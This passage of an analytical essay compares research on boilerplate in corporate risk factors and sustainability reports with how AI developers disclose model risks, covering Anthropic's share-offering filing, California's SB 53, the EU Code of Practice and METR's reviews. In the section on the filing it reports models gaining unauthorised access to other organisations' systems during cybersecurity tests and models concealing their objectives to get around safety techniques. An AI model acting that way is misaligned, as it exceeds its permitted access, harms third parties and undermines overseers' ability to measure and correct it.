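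These results are correlations, as Cazier and colleagues acknowledge. Companies that use more boilerplate may also write better warnings in ways the study did not measure. The court sample includes only companies that shareholders had sued, so it can't show whether vague warnings prevent lawsuits. The difference in SEC letters is too small to explain by itself why so many companies use similar language.

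In the version published in 2021, Cazier and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions and also found that companies borrow wording from others in their industry more often after a judge accepts it. Judges' rulings on a company's risk factors also prompt its competitors to lengthen theirs.

### The argument in general form

These findings fit an argument that could apply to any document in which a company describes its own risks:

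1. Specific detail costs the company that publishes it. Rivals can use it, lawyers can quote it, and later events can contradict it.
2. Reviewers mostly object to missing items and to text that differs from what similar companies write.
3. Companies copy wording that has passed review.
4. Readers do not reward detail enough to make up for its cost.

General wording therefore survives, even though the people who review it say they dislike it.

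For listed companies, the evidence of copying is strong. *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a commentary by the law firm Allen Matkins, quotes a study of the Covid-19 warnings that 3,000 companies published between 2020 and 2023. In it, law professors Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard found widespread "follow the leader" copying of the earliest warnings. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and his co-authors that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and of SEC comments on them. The firm uses it to help clients write disclosures and to estimate how likely each client is to receive an SEC comment letter.

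The rewards for detail are less clear. Specific risk factors can lower a share price as well as raise it, so managers can't count on a benefit. Detail may also help analysts judge a company more accurately, which a company in trouble may not want.

Dunshee (2018), in *Generic Risk Factors*, a note for corporate lawyers, advises companies to compare their risk factors with those of their peers, because nobody wants to be an outlier. But she warns them not to describe an event that has already happened as hypothetical, and cites a $35 million enforcement case against Yahoo over cybersecurity. Companies therefore have good reason to keep their language about future risks general while describing past incidents precisely.

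Atkins has proposed two ways to change these incentives. Someone could publish a standard list of risks that affect most companies, which each company would refer to instead of rewriting. Or the SEC could protect companies from liability for failing to mention the effects of widely publicised events likely to affect most businesses. This protection would directly reduce the penalty for omission, which is the main reason companies include everything.

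### What detail costs an AI developer

AI developers often give competition as a reason for withholding information, and publicly traded companies that spend heavily on research write less specific risk factors. This supports the claim that disclosing details puts companies at a competitive disadvantage, but it doesn't show that every omission protects a real secret.

Later events can also contradict a detailed disclosure. If Anthropic had written in its February 2026 risk report only that it took the risk seriously, it would have had no rating to correct in August. Critics can use the same details that make a disclosure informative, as the reviewers of Anthropic's RNA test did, so a developer can't easily inform readers without exposing itself to criticism.

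There is less evidence on lawsuits, and the safe harbour does little to explain the general language in model reports. It covers projections and plans, so it might protect a promise to add safeguards next year, but not a statement that a model answered 41% of the questions correctly, which describes a past result. It also applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, which excludes private developers. Still, lawyers at any company will know that a precise claim is easier to prove false than a vague one.

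### What raters of AI documents object to

Loosely worded presence indicators create much the same incentive as the SEC's letters. A developer loses a point for leaving an item out and gains nothing for writing more than the minimum.

An SEC reviewer may overlook a filing because it resembles the others, but the Transparency Index shows a developer's missing items next to its rivals' disclosures. A developer that only matched the average would score well below the best marks Reed and colleagues recorded for each criterion. Raters can also rewrite an item once they see companies meeting it with empty phrases, as the Index's raters did in 2025.

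AI disclosures are easier to review closely because there are few developers. SEC staff have thousands of annual reports to read, but the Index covered only thirteen companies in 2025, and a few specialists can go through that many system cards in full. A single developer that publishes something new can also change what readers expect of the others. Some AI raters reward sameness, though the stricter ones clearly don't. The studies of system cards described earlier did not test whether general wording protects a developer from criticism, so there is no AI figure to compare with the 13.7 points in court.

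### Copying and the pace of change

Those studies did not measure copying between developers either. Developers have less reason to copy each other than listed companies do, because they have no long series of court rulings from which to learn which phrases are legally safe. The closest example is Anthropic reusing its own text when it gave the Index one stock answer to many different questions.

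Tests of AI models also change quickly. A paragraph describing the tools, time limits and scores from tests of last year's model is mostly useless for this year's. Specific text is therefore harder to copy, but it also takes more work to keep up to date. A sentence such as "We tested the model extensively with internal and external experts" can be reused without revision, so rapid change could favour general wording even if no developer looked at a competitor's report.

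### Rewards for publishing detail

The stock market does not reward developers for most model reports, because private developers have no publicly traded shares and one model's safety tests are unlikely to visibly affect the share price of a company as large as Google. If investors' attention were the only reason to be specific, system cards should be even vaguer than annual reports.

Some disclosures are much more detailed than general risk language, such as Anthropic's system card of June 2026, and IBM has given the Index information that no other company disclosed. These companies may want customers, governments or researchers to trust them, or may think that openness is right. In either case, the benefits of detail sometimes outweigh the disadvantages, so companies can resist the tendency to write in general terms.

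The argument better predicts which details companies leave out. They readily publish scores that help their marketing, but seldom the code and prompts that outsiders would need to check them. Even more rarely do they state what results would change their conclusions. This is probably the riskiest detail for a developer to disclose, because any reader could then hold the developer to it.

### Anthropic's share-offering filing

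Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, so it had to write risk factors in addition to its system cards. We can therefore compare two kinds of document from one company, written about the same models and with largely the same knowledge. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta wrote for its own offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

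Anthropic warns in this section that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is alarming but does little to help readers judge any particular model, since Anthropic could have written it whether its latest model was safe or dangerous. It gives no probability, although Nolan notes that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour and published test results that readers could weigh against the rating.

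The general statements in the two documents also tend to differ in tone. A company selling shares can get into trouble for leaving out a risk, so it has reason to warn about everything. A company releasing a model wants people to use it, so its general statements are more likely to be reassuring. Readers learn little from either, and counting alarming sentences would be as poor a guide to the risk as counting reassuring ones.

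Other parts of the filing are specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Dunshee's advice would produce this mixture of precise incidents and general warnings about the future, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

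Some passages have no figures but are still informative, because a developer whose models had not behaved as described could not honestly have written them. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

The U.S. Code excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering from the statutory safe harbour, unless the SEC provides otherwise. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the sale as an initial public offering, with no earlier public market for the shares, so the safe harbour does not explain the length of the section. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that the exclusion keeps managers from making almost any public projections in such offerings. Anthropic therefore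 had a legal reason to avoid precise forecasts.

Anthropic's warnings may still protect it under "bespeaks caution", an older, judge-made doctrine that lets a court treat a mistaken forecast as immaterial if the company published adequate warnings with it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that both public and private companies can use the doctrine and recommends including such warnings in offering documents. Once Anthropic is listed and files regular reports, the statutory safe harbour can also cover forecasts in its annual reports.

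Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 filing is. Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, objects in his close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He considers such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks some parts deserve attention.

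In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. Risk factors are meant for people deciding whether to buy shares, so harm to the public tends to appear in them as a cost to the business. For example, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry might be able to cover.

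## Quantity and quality in sustainability reporting

Many companies publish sustainability reports about their effects on the wider public, which risk factors mostly leave out. Investors call this environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, and it covers matters such as greenhouse gas emissions, workplace injuries and board independence. Firms such as MSCI and Sustainalytics rate companies partly on this information and sell the ratings to investors. Outsiders have scored ESG reports for years, often by counting items, and can check some of the contents against official records.

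Researchers distinguish the quantity of a company's disclosure from its quality because two theories make opposite predictions about quantity. According to voluntary disclosure theory, companies that perform well disclose more because good figures raise their market value. Economists call this signalling. Legitimacy theory predicts that companies that perform badly disclose more, to protect their reputations. Studies that measured only quantity have found support for both theories.

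### Counting items and weighting them

Quality has several dimensions. For a company's use of water, for example, they could be:

- precision: the company states which sites and which year its figures cover
- numbers: it reports using 4.1 million cubic metres, instead of "less water"
- balance: it includes the factory where use rose as well as those where it fell
- comparability: it uses the same method as last year, and the same one as its competitors
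- forward-looking targets: it commits itself to a stated cut by a stated year

A report can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A company that gives exact figures only for the sites where water use fell is precise but unbalanced. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of 828 US-listed companies, therefore scores climate passages separately for tone, commitment, specificity and targets. But about 80% of research on environmental reporting assesses quality on only one or two dimensions, according to a finding cited in *Does More Mean Better?* (Calabrese, Costa and colleagues, 2020).

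Hummel and Schlick (2016), in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, separated the quality of disclosure from its quantity. They checked each company's reporting for 14 items, such as waste, staff turnover and child labour. An item counted as high-quality disclosure if the company gave figures for the whole business that met the minimum set by the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which publishes widely used guidelines. Any other information on the item counted as low-quality disclosure. Each company got a separate total for each kind.

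A single index has to combine the two totals:

score = full figures + w × mere mentions

The weight w is the value of a mention compared with a full figure. If w is 1, the index is a plain count, like a sum of loosely worded presence indicators. The three companies below are invented.

| Company | Full figures | Mere mentions | No information | Count (w = 1) | Half weight (w = 0.5) | Figures only (w = 0) |
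|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 7.5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

Company C has the highest count but published no full figures, and it falls to last place if a mention earns half a point. The count also doesn't distinguish A from B, although A published more than three times as many figures. The choice of weight is a judgement about what readers need, and so is the choice to use a plain count, which gives a mention the same weight as a figure.

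### Whether better performers disclose more

Hummel and Schlick applied their method to 195 listed European companies for 2011. They assessed performance on eight measures, including energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and time lost to accidents, each scaled within the company's industry. Better performers published more high-quality items, while worse performers published more low-quality ones. If good performers resemble company A and poor performers resemble company B, both theories are right, and counting items can fail to separate good performers from poor ones.

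The main weakness is that the companies reported their own performance figures. Where a figure covered only part of a business, the researchers extrapolated it to the rest, so the companies with the poorest disclosure also had the least reliable performance scores. The pattern held separately for companies whose reports had been checked by an independent firm and for those whose reports had not.

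Calabrese and colleagues avoided this weakness by using certified carbon dioxide figures from the register of the EU's emissions trading scheme. Of the 237 Italian companies with complete records for 2008 to 2013, only 50 had published sustainability reports. They counted the environmental indicators given as numbers in each of these companies' 2013 reports and found between 1 and 15. They then compared this count with the change in the company's emissions per euro of revenue.

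Companies that reported more indicators had slightly worse trends in emissions, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.25 on three measures. Emissions per euro had not fallen at 10 of the 17 companies with the most complete reports, compared with 3 of the 17 with the least complete.

This evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, and with 50 companies it is borderline statistically significant. Emissions per euro also rise when revenue falls, and Italy was in recession for much of the period. The result doesn't directly contradict Hummel and Schlick's, because Calabrese and colleagues measured improvement over time instead of performance relative to the industry. A company that was already clean in 2008 had less room to improve.

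Calabrese and colleagues suggest that the result may reveal a "credibility gap" between the companies' reports and their conduct. But a company that publishes figures showing its emissions rising has informed its readers, and carbon dioxide was the indicator these companies disclosed most often. Readers could have learned about the bad trend from the figures, but if they only counted them, they might have taken the longer list as a sign of commitment.

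### Quantity bias in commercial ratings

Professional raters may make that mistake too. Chen, Mussalli and von Behren (2021), in *The Unreasonable Attractiveness of More ESG Data*, describe a "quantity bias", a tendency to think better of companies with more public data, even when the data are unremarkable. They studied 2,990 companies and 654 kinds of ESG data from 2013 to 2019. For each year, they compared the change in a company's MSCI rating with the change in the number of data items that Bloomberg held on it, adjusting for company size and year.

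Ratings tended to rise with the amount of data. The size of the effect is unclear because the published standard error is larger than the coefficient, which is inconsistent with the strong statistical significance the paper reports. One of the numbers is probably a misprint. The relationship was positive in all ten industries that the researchers examined separately, but it was significant at the usual 5% level only for utilities. The cost of raising money also fell for companies with more data, which gave them a financial reason to publish more.

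Chen and Mussalli work for PanAgora, an asset manager that develops its own ESG investment strategies, and von Behren works for Google. PanAgora gains if investors distrust ready-made ratings, which is a reason to read the interpretation with some caution.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Analysts may suspect that a company with little public data has something to hide. Or the rating method itself may reward publication, because many items are presence indicators, for which a rater only checks whether the company has a certain policy, such as one on human rights.

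They also considered the objection that good companies may simply have more good news to publish. To test it, they adjusted the ratings for company size, divided the companies into ten groups by rating, and compared the groups on a sample of the underlying data. The share of independent directors was 57% in the top group and between 49% and 54% in the other nine, where it did not rise steadily with rating. The top group also looked better on some other measures, but among the other nine groups, ratings had little visible connection with the companies' data. This fits a quantity bias, although the researchers checked only about a dozen measures, and several of these, such as the number of directors, are doubtful signs of good conduct.

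### The case for quantity as a signal

A company that knows its figures are good loses little by publishing them, while one with bad figures has a reason to withhold them. If most companies behave this way, the amount a company discloses is useful evidence of its performance, even to someone who never reads the contents.

*ESG Performance and Disclosure* (Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl, 2019) found that large companies that disclosed more ESG data tended to rank higher for ESG quality. The study used 4,084 yearly observations of companies in six countries from 2015 to 2018. It measured the amount of data each company disclosed with a Bloomberg score of up to 100, and ESG quality with a Sustainalytics ranking from 0 to 100. Each additional disclosure point was associated with about 1.3 more points in the quality ranking.

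The link was weaker in some countries where companies face more pressure to disclose. It was 1.34 points in the United States, which had few requirements, 1.12 in the United Kingdom and 0.85 in France, where the law requires large investors to report how they take ESG into account. Signalling would produce this difference, because publishing no longer distinguishes willing companies when nearly every company has to publish.

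The comparison between countries is less clear than it looks from those three figures. Japan's figure was 1.45 even though it had modelled its investor code on the British one, but the code reaches fewer investors in Japan. French companies already averaged 80 out of 100 in the quality ranking, so their scores had little room to rise, which alone could have weakened the link.

A more serious problem is that Sustainalytics counts disclosure as part of quality, so some of the link between the two scores is built in. Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues defend using a single rater by pointing to high correlations between rating firms, but Chen and colleagues cite a study of six such firms in which the average correlation was only about 0.54, compared with more than 0.95 for credit ratings.

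### Telling a signal from a bias

Both explanations predict that companies with more public data will have better ratings, so another study of that relationship can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for other comparisons.

| Comparison | If good performers disclose more | If raters reward quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Official records of performance | companies that disclose more perform better | companies that disclose more need not perform better |
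| A company publishes extra figures that are only average | its rating should not rise | its rating rises |
| A law makes every company publish the same items | the amount no longer indicates performance | ratings rise at companies that had been silent, without any change in conduct |

Each of these studies comes close to one of the comparisons. Calabrese and colleagues used official records and found no sign that companies with fuller reports did better, but their sample was small and they used only one measure. Chen and colleagues followed companies as they published more data, but a company may also improve in the year it publishes more, so its higher rating could be deserved. Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues compared countries with different rules, which is less convincing than following the same companies before and after a new law.

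Both explanations could be true. Good companies may have disclosed more in the past, and raters may have learned to treat volume as a proxy for performance. Volume then becomes a less reliable proxy as poor performers discover they can improve their ratings by publishing more.

### Separate reports, outside checks and public pledges

Instead of counting items, raters could look for signs that a company takes reporting seriously, such as publishing a separate sustainability report, paying an outside firm to check it, or following a recognised guideline. *CSR reporting practices and the quality of disclosure* (Michelon, Pilonato and Ricceri, 2015) tests these three practices. It measures the quality of disclosure by its content, the type of information (how the company described an issue) and management's approach to the subject.

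On average, companies that used the practices did not provide better information, and the researchers concluded that the practices were largely symbolic. They found a limited exception. Among companies that disclosed their actual performance, those that followed the GRI guidelines were more likely to give balanced, comparable and precise information. This makes sense because a guideline can specify how to present a figure, while publishing a report separately does not change its text. Outside checks may still have been worthwhile, since they are meant to catch errors and a vague statement can be free of them.

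Public pledges are no more reliable as a sign. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and to judge whether each one was specific. Their index is close to the measures of non-specific wording in risk factors, but it covers only promises:

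cheap talk = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

A company that makes ten commitments, six of them without details, scores 0.6. In slides on the study, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues present results from 14,584 annual reports. The reports cover 2010 to 2020 and come from companies in an index of about 1,500 large firms.

| What the company did or faced | Difference in cheap talk |
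|---|---|
| Publicly supported the TCFD, a voluntary framework for climate disclosure | 0.035 higher |
| Announced an emissions target for outside experts to verify | no clear difference |
| Was a target of Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses selected companies on climate | 0.063 lower |

The differences are small, and the one for TCFD supporters was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at 2017 to 2020. The result for Climate Action 100+ still held. The investors chose which companies to press, so those companies may also have faced other pressure. Still, a company plausibly writes more specifically when a large shareholder asks about particular promises than when it has only endorsed a general framework.

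Bingler and colleagues also compared cheap talk with later growth in emissions. They found no link over the whole period, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more. Total emissions include those of suppliers and customers, which companies had begun to report more fully, so part of the apparent growth may have come from better reporting. For emissions from a company's own operations and energy use, whether a link appeared depended on the statistical adjustments.

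### Mandatory reporting in the European Union

Voluntary disclosure had become less useful as a signal even before the EU's current rules took effect. In *Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models*, Forster, Keil and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for 501 ESG indicators in the reports of Europe's 600 largest listed companies from 2014 to 2023. The average number of disclosed indicators rose by 52.4%, according to LMU Munich's summary of the study, *Sustainability reports* (2026). Companies with low ESG ratings disclosed 39.4% fewer indicators than the top tenth in 2014, but only 6.8% fewer in 2023, by which time investors could learn very little by comparing companies on the number of indicators they disclosed.

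The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) then required large companies to report under detailed common standards, starting with the 2024 financial year. Hummel and Schlick note that companies had often failed to comply with earlier national rules. *Evidence from the DAX40* (Großkopf, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) examined 34 of Germany's largest listed companies. The companies' reports grew by 30% in the first year under the directive. In the second year they were about 5% shorter, which was not a statistically significant change, but the companies with the longest reports cut them by 10%.

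Quality also improved in some measurable ways. In the second year, the German reports had fewer repeated sentences and more tables and numbers. More companies also revised figures from earlier years, mostly because they had updated their calculation methods. *State of Play 2026* (2026), from EFRAG, which drafted the EU standards, describes reporting across Europe as mostly unchanged in the second year, but with more plans for the transition to a low-carbon economy.

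Comparability may have improved the most. Maximilian Müller, one of the researchers on the German study, told the sustainability publication Trellis that more than 1,100 reports under the directive have become longer, more standardised and easier to compare. Companies used to choose their own measures, but now they report items such as energy intensity in a relatively uniform way. Bayer moved its storytelling into a separate report. In the Jamaica Stock Exchange's *Early CSRD Filings Reveal How Mandatory EU Disclosure Is Reshaping Corporate Sustainability*, a repost of a news article, Müller calls the new reports "less PR, more 10-K-like", which is only partly a compliment given the state of risk factors in 10-Ks.

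The advocacy group Frank Bold reviewed 100 first-year reports and concluded that the directive had pushed companies beyond box-ticking. But according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the study also found that 15% of companies left out categories of supply-chain and customer emissions that are typical for their sector, and that many omitted important parts of their transition plans.

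The directive therefore seems to have increased both the volume of reporting and some kinds of quality. But these studies mostly describe the reports themselves, and more numbers don't necessarily help readers judge a company. The studies also can't separate the effect of the law from changes that would have happened anyway. Großkopf and colleagues are working on a better test of that effect, which compares about 1,000 EU companies with similar companies elsewhere.

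### What carries over to AI documents

Raters of AI documents can avoid the problem with plain counts by counting figures and mentions separately, as Hummel and Schlick did. Michelon and colleagues' results are also a reason not to give a developer much credit just for issuing a separate risk report or citing a framework.

As with sustainability reports, publishing tests for biological risk will probably become a weaker signal as more developers do it. The climate research suggests that detailed questions from outsiders, like those from the reviewers of Anthropic's RNA test, may improve disclosure more than general pledges do.

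Statistical studies are much harder to repeat for AI companies because there are so few of them. Among the thirteen companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a link as weak as the one among the Italian companies would go undetected.

The greatest difference is that outsiders can check a company's carbon dioxide emissions more easily than a model's dangerous abilities. Carbon dioxide has a common unit, and the EU register holds certified figures for each year, whatever a company puts in its report. Dangerous abilities have no such unit or register. A model's score depends on how testers elicit its abilities, and outsiders may have no access to the version that matters most. Past harm can't substitute for these measurements either. Factories emit carbon dioxide every year, but until somebody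 tries to use a model to make a biological weapon, one that could help may have the same clean record as one that couldn't.

Independent tests, such as those the UK AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, can partly fill the gap. But an outside tester usually needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, while a company can't keep its emissions out of the EU register.

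## Checkbox compliance, the law and justified withholding

There is no public register of models' dangerous abilities, so readers depend on what developers write. Developers write partly to satisfy a list, such as a rater's indicators or legal disclosure requirements. Checkbox compliance occurs when a document covers every item on the list and the checker accepts it, but a careful reader's estimate of the risk hardly changes.

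Whether a passage counts as checkbox compliance therefore depends on the list, since a stricter item would reject the bare passage on biological risk quoted at the start. The term also applies only to items meant to inform readers about risk. A developer that lists the languages its model supports has answered the question fully, and nobody expected that answer to change an estimate of risk.

This definition doesn't depend on the developer's motives. One company might publish an empty sentence to hide a bad result, another because its lawyers cut the numbers, and another because an employee copied last year's text. Readers learn equally little in each case and can't tell which reason applies. Proof of intent is usually in drafts and emails that outsiders never see, and public behaviour gives only hints. For example, Anthropic's stock answer to the Transparency Index suggests a routine but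 doesn't reveal a motive. Intent still matters when deciding whether to punish a company.

### Lies, selected results, silence and short answers

Developers can also leave readers uninformed in other ways, and a short answer isn't always bad. Suppose a developer ran the virology test described earlier, with its 55% cut-off.

| Practice | What the developer writes | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
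| Checkbox compliance | "We tested the model extensively for biological risk." | learns almost nothing, because the sentence fits nearly any model |
| False statement | "The model scored 41%", when it scored 61% | revises the estimate in the wrong direction |
| Selective reporting | full results of the one test the model passed, and nothing on four it failed | trusts the result too much |
| Silence | nothing about biological risk | can see that the subject is missing |
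| Honest brevity | "We did not test this model for biological risk." | learns something important from one sentence |

Under a loosely worded presence indicator, the vague sentence, the false score and the selected result would each get a point. The frank admission would probably get none, although it is the most useful of the five.

Selective reporting misleads readers even when the published results are true. In the earlier example, 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones passed a test, and a published pass lowered the reader's estimate of danger from 10% to 1.2%. Suppose that a developer instead runs five such tests, each independent of the others, and publishes only one that the model passed. A dangerous model has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of failing all five, so the developer has at least one pass to publish 41% of the time. A safe model almost always passes at least one. A reader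 who knows about this practice should therefore lower the estimate only to about 4.4%, but a reader who doesn't know about the other tests will still lower it to 1.2%.

### Ceremonial compliance

Sociologists call a related idea ceremonial compliance. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many procedures and departments because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. These bring support and legitimacy even if they do little for the work. Formal rules often conflict with daily work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also avoid close inspection and rely on everyone to assume good faith, all of which can happen without anyone lying.

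Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but doing so does little to achieve the rule's purpose. They argued that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more proof that organisations carry out their policies.

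Checkbox compliance in AI disclosures is closer to means–ends decoupling. A developer may run every test it promised and write something under every heading, and readers may still be unable to judge the model. Inspectors who checked only whether the tests took place would catch a developer that never ran them, but they would find nothing wrong with a diligent, uninformative report. Making such a report useful to readers requires better items on the checklist.

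### What California's law requires

Some of these lists are now law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of the duties concerning risk apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The bill defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

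The legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not all "consistent and sufficient" and called for "standardized, and objective reporting". The duties it imposed are looser than that. The table gives a plain reading of each duty, though a court might read them more strictly.

| Duty | Operative words | Would a bare mention be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, including thresholds | Probably, if the policy addresses every topic |
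| Publish basic facts about a new model | "release date", "languages supported", "intended uses" and similar items | Yes, and simple facts need no more |
| Report on the new model's risks | "summaries" of the assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | Possibly, since a summary can be very short |
| Explain a material change to the policy | "a justification for that modification" | No, but almost any reason might do |
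| Avoid deceiving readers about catastrophic risk | no "materially false or misleading statement" | Yes, if it is true and does not mislead |
| Account for redactions | "describe the character and justification of the redaction" | No, the developer has to describe what it removed and why |

The law sets no minimum length or content for a summary. A large developer doesn't have to give a score, a cut-off or any account of elicitation, and it is "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice. It could plausibly comply by writing, "We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework, found the risk acceptable and consulted one outside evaluator." Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and would find it hard to prove that this sentence is not a summary.

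Large developers must also comply with the safety policies they publish. This gives them a reason to write vague policies, because outsiders can rarely show that a developer broke a promise to add "appropriate safeguards where warranted".

The ban on misleading statements comes closest to a duty to inform. It might apply to the developer that published one pass and hid four failures, because readers would draw a false conclusion from a true statement. But the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a sentence too vague to create any belief is unlikely to mislead.

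Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the removed information for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what they removed and why. These duties apply only to redactions, so a developer that never writes a score into the document does not have to explain the omission or keep the score.

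The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Those audits could have tested whether a thin summary matched the evidence behind it. Large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see them.

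### Europe and New York

The European Union asks for much more detail, but mostly for its officials to read. In July 2025 it published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each one. They must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins they allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. They must also explain how they ran and scored their tests and how they elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

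A bare mention would satisfy almost none of this. The conditions under which the justification fails resemble the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues found in none of the three spring 2025 model reports.

The public can expect much less, because signatories publish only a summarised version, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published, and they need to describe the results only at a high level. A developer could therefore send the AI Office something like the detailed virology passage and give the public something close to the bare one.

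The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stricter rule on records. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, although they could have kept the records private. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

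### Good reasons to withhold detail

Developers should keep some details private. If a company published which steps of weapon-making its model helps with most reliably, an attacker would know when to use it. Publishing every test question could let later models learn the answers, and publishing training details could help competitors and speed up a race many people consider dangerous.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two of these reasons for withholding details, that they could help attackers and that they are commercially sensitive. It proposes giving outside evaluators deep access to Anthropic's information and letting them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This protects the details better than publishing them would, and readers still don't have to rely only on the company's own account.

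Even an excellent reason for withholding a result provides no evidence that the result was good.

### Four ways to withhold the same scores

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can guide a novice through each step of making a pathogen and decides not to publish the scores. The statements below are invented.

| How the developer withholds the scores | What it writes | What a reader may infer |
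|---|---|---|
| With an attestation | "We have removed the scores. The Calder Institute has seen them and confirms that the model stayed below our cut-off at every step." | The model probably passed, if the institute is competent and free to disagree |
| With a specific reason | "We have removed the score for each step, because attackers could learn where the model is most useful." | The omission makes sense, but the scores could be good or bad |
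| With a general reason | "We have left out some information for security reasons." | Something is missing, and it may or may not be important |
| Without notice | "We tested the model thoroughly for biological risk." | Almost nothing, and the reader may not realise that the scores exist |

An attestation can be as valuable as publication. Under the earlier percentages, an institute that always reported passes and failures correctly would lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%, just as a published pass would. But if there were a one-in-five chance that the institute would sign regardless of the result, because it had seen too little or feared losing access, it would vouch for 28% of dangerous models and 92% of safe ones. The estimate would then fall only to 3.3%.

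Readers therefore need to know how much the attesting body saw, whether it depends on the developer and what the developer could make it delete. Anthropic holds that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. A good attestation also covers the details that matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato went further and listed what METR had removed, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato stated that none of the removed material had affected the conclusions.

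When a developer gives a specific reason for withholding information, readers can check whether the reason fits what was left out. If the developer explains why it withheld the scores but also leaves out the number of test runs, readers can ask about the runs. Readers who are given only a general reason know that they should ask something, but they can't tell what to ask about.

Withholding information without saying so is the most misleading kind of withholding, because readers may assume the document is complete. Even a well-disposed reader has to guess whether anything important is missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August 2026 report, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

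Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that AI safety is ready to rely so heavily on attestations. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Evaluators must therefore use their own judgement, which other researchers can't examine or improve unless they see the evidence. Her objection is weaker for narrow facts, such as whether a score was below a published cut-off, because confirming them takes little judgement.

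### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, with different access and different rules about redaction.

| Date and subject | What METR saw | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | drafts of the report with and without redactions, and other evidence | METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance |
| May 2026, automated research | the published report and some non-public evidence | the report had none for METR to assess |
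| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
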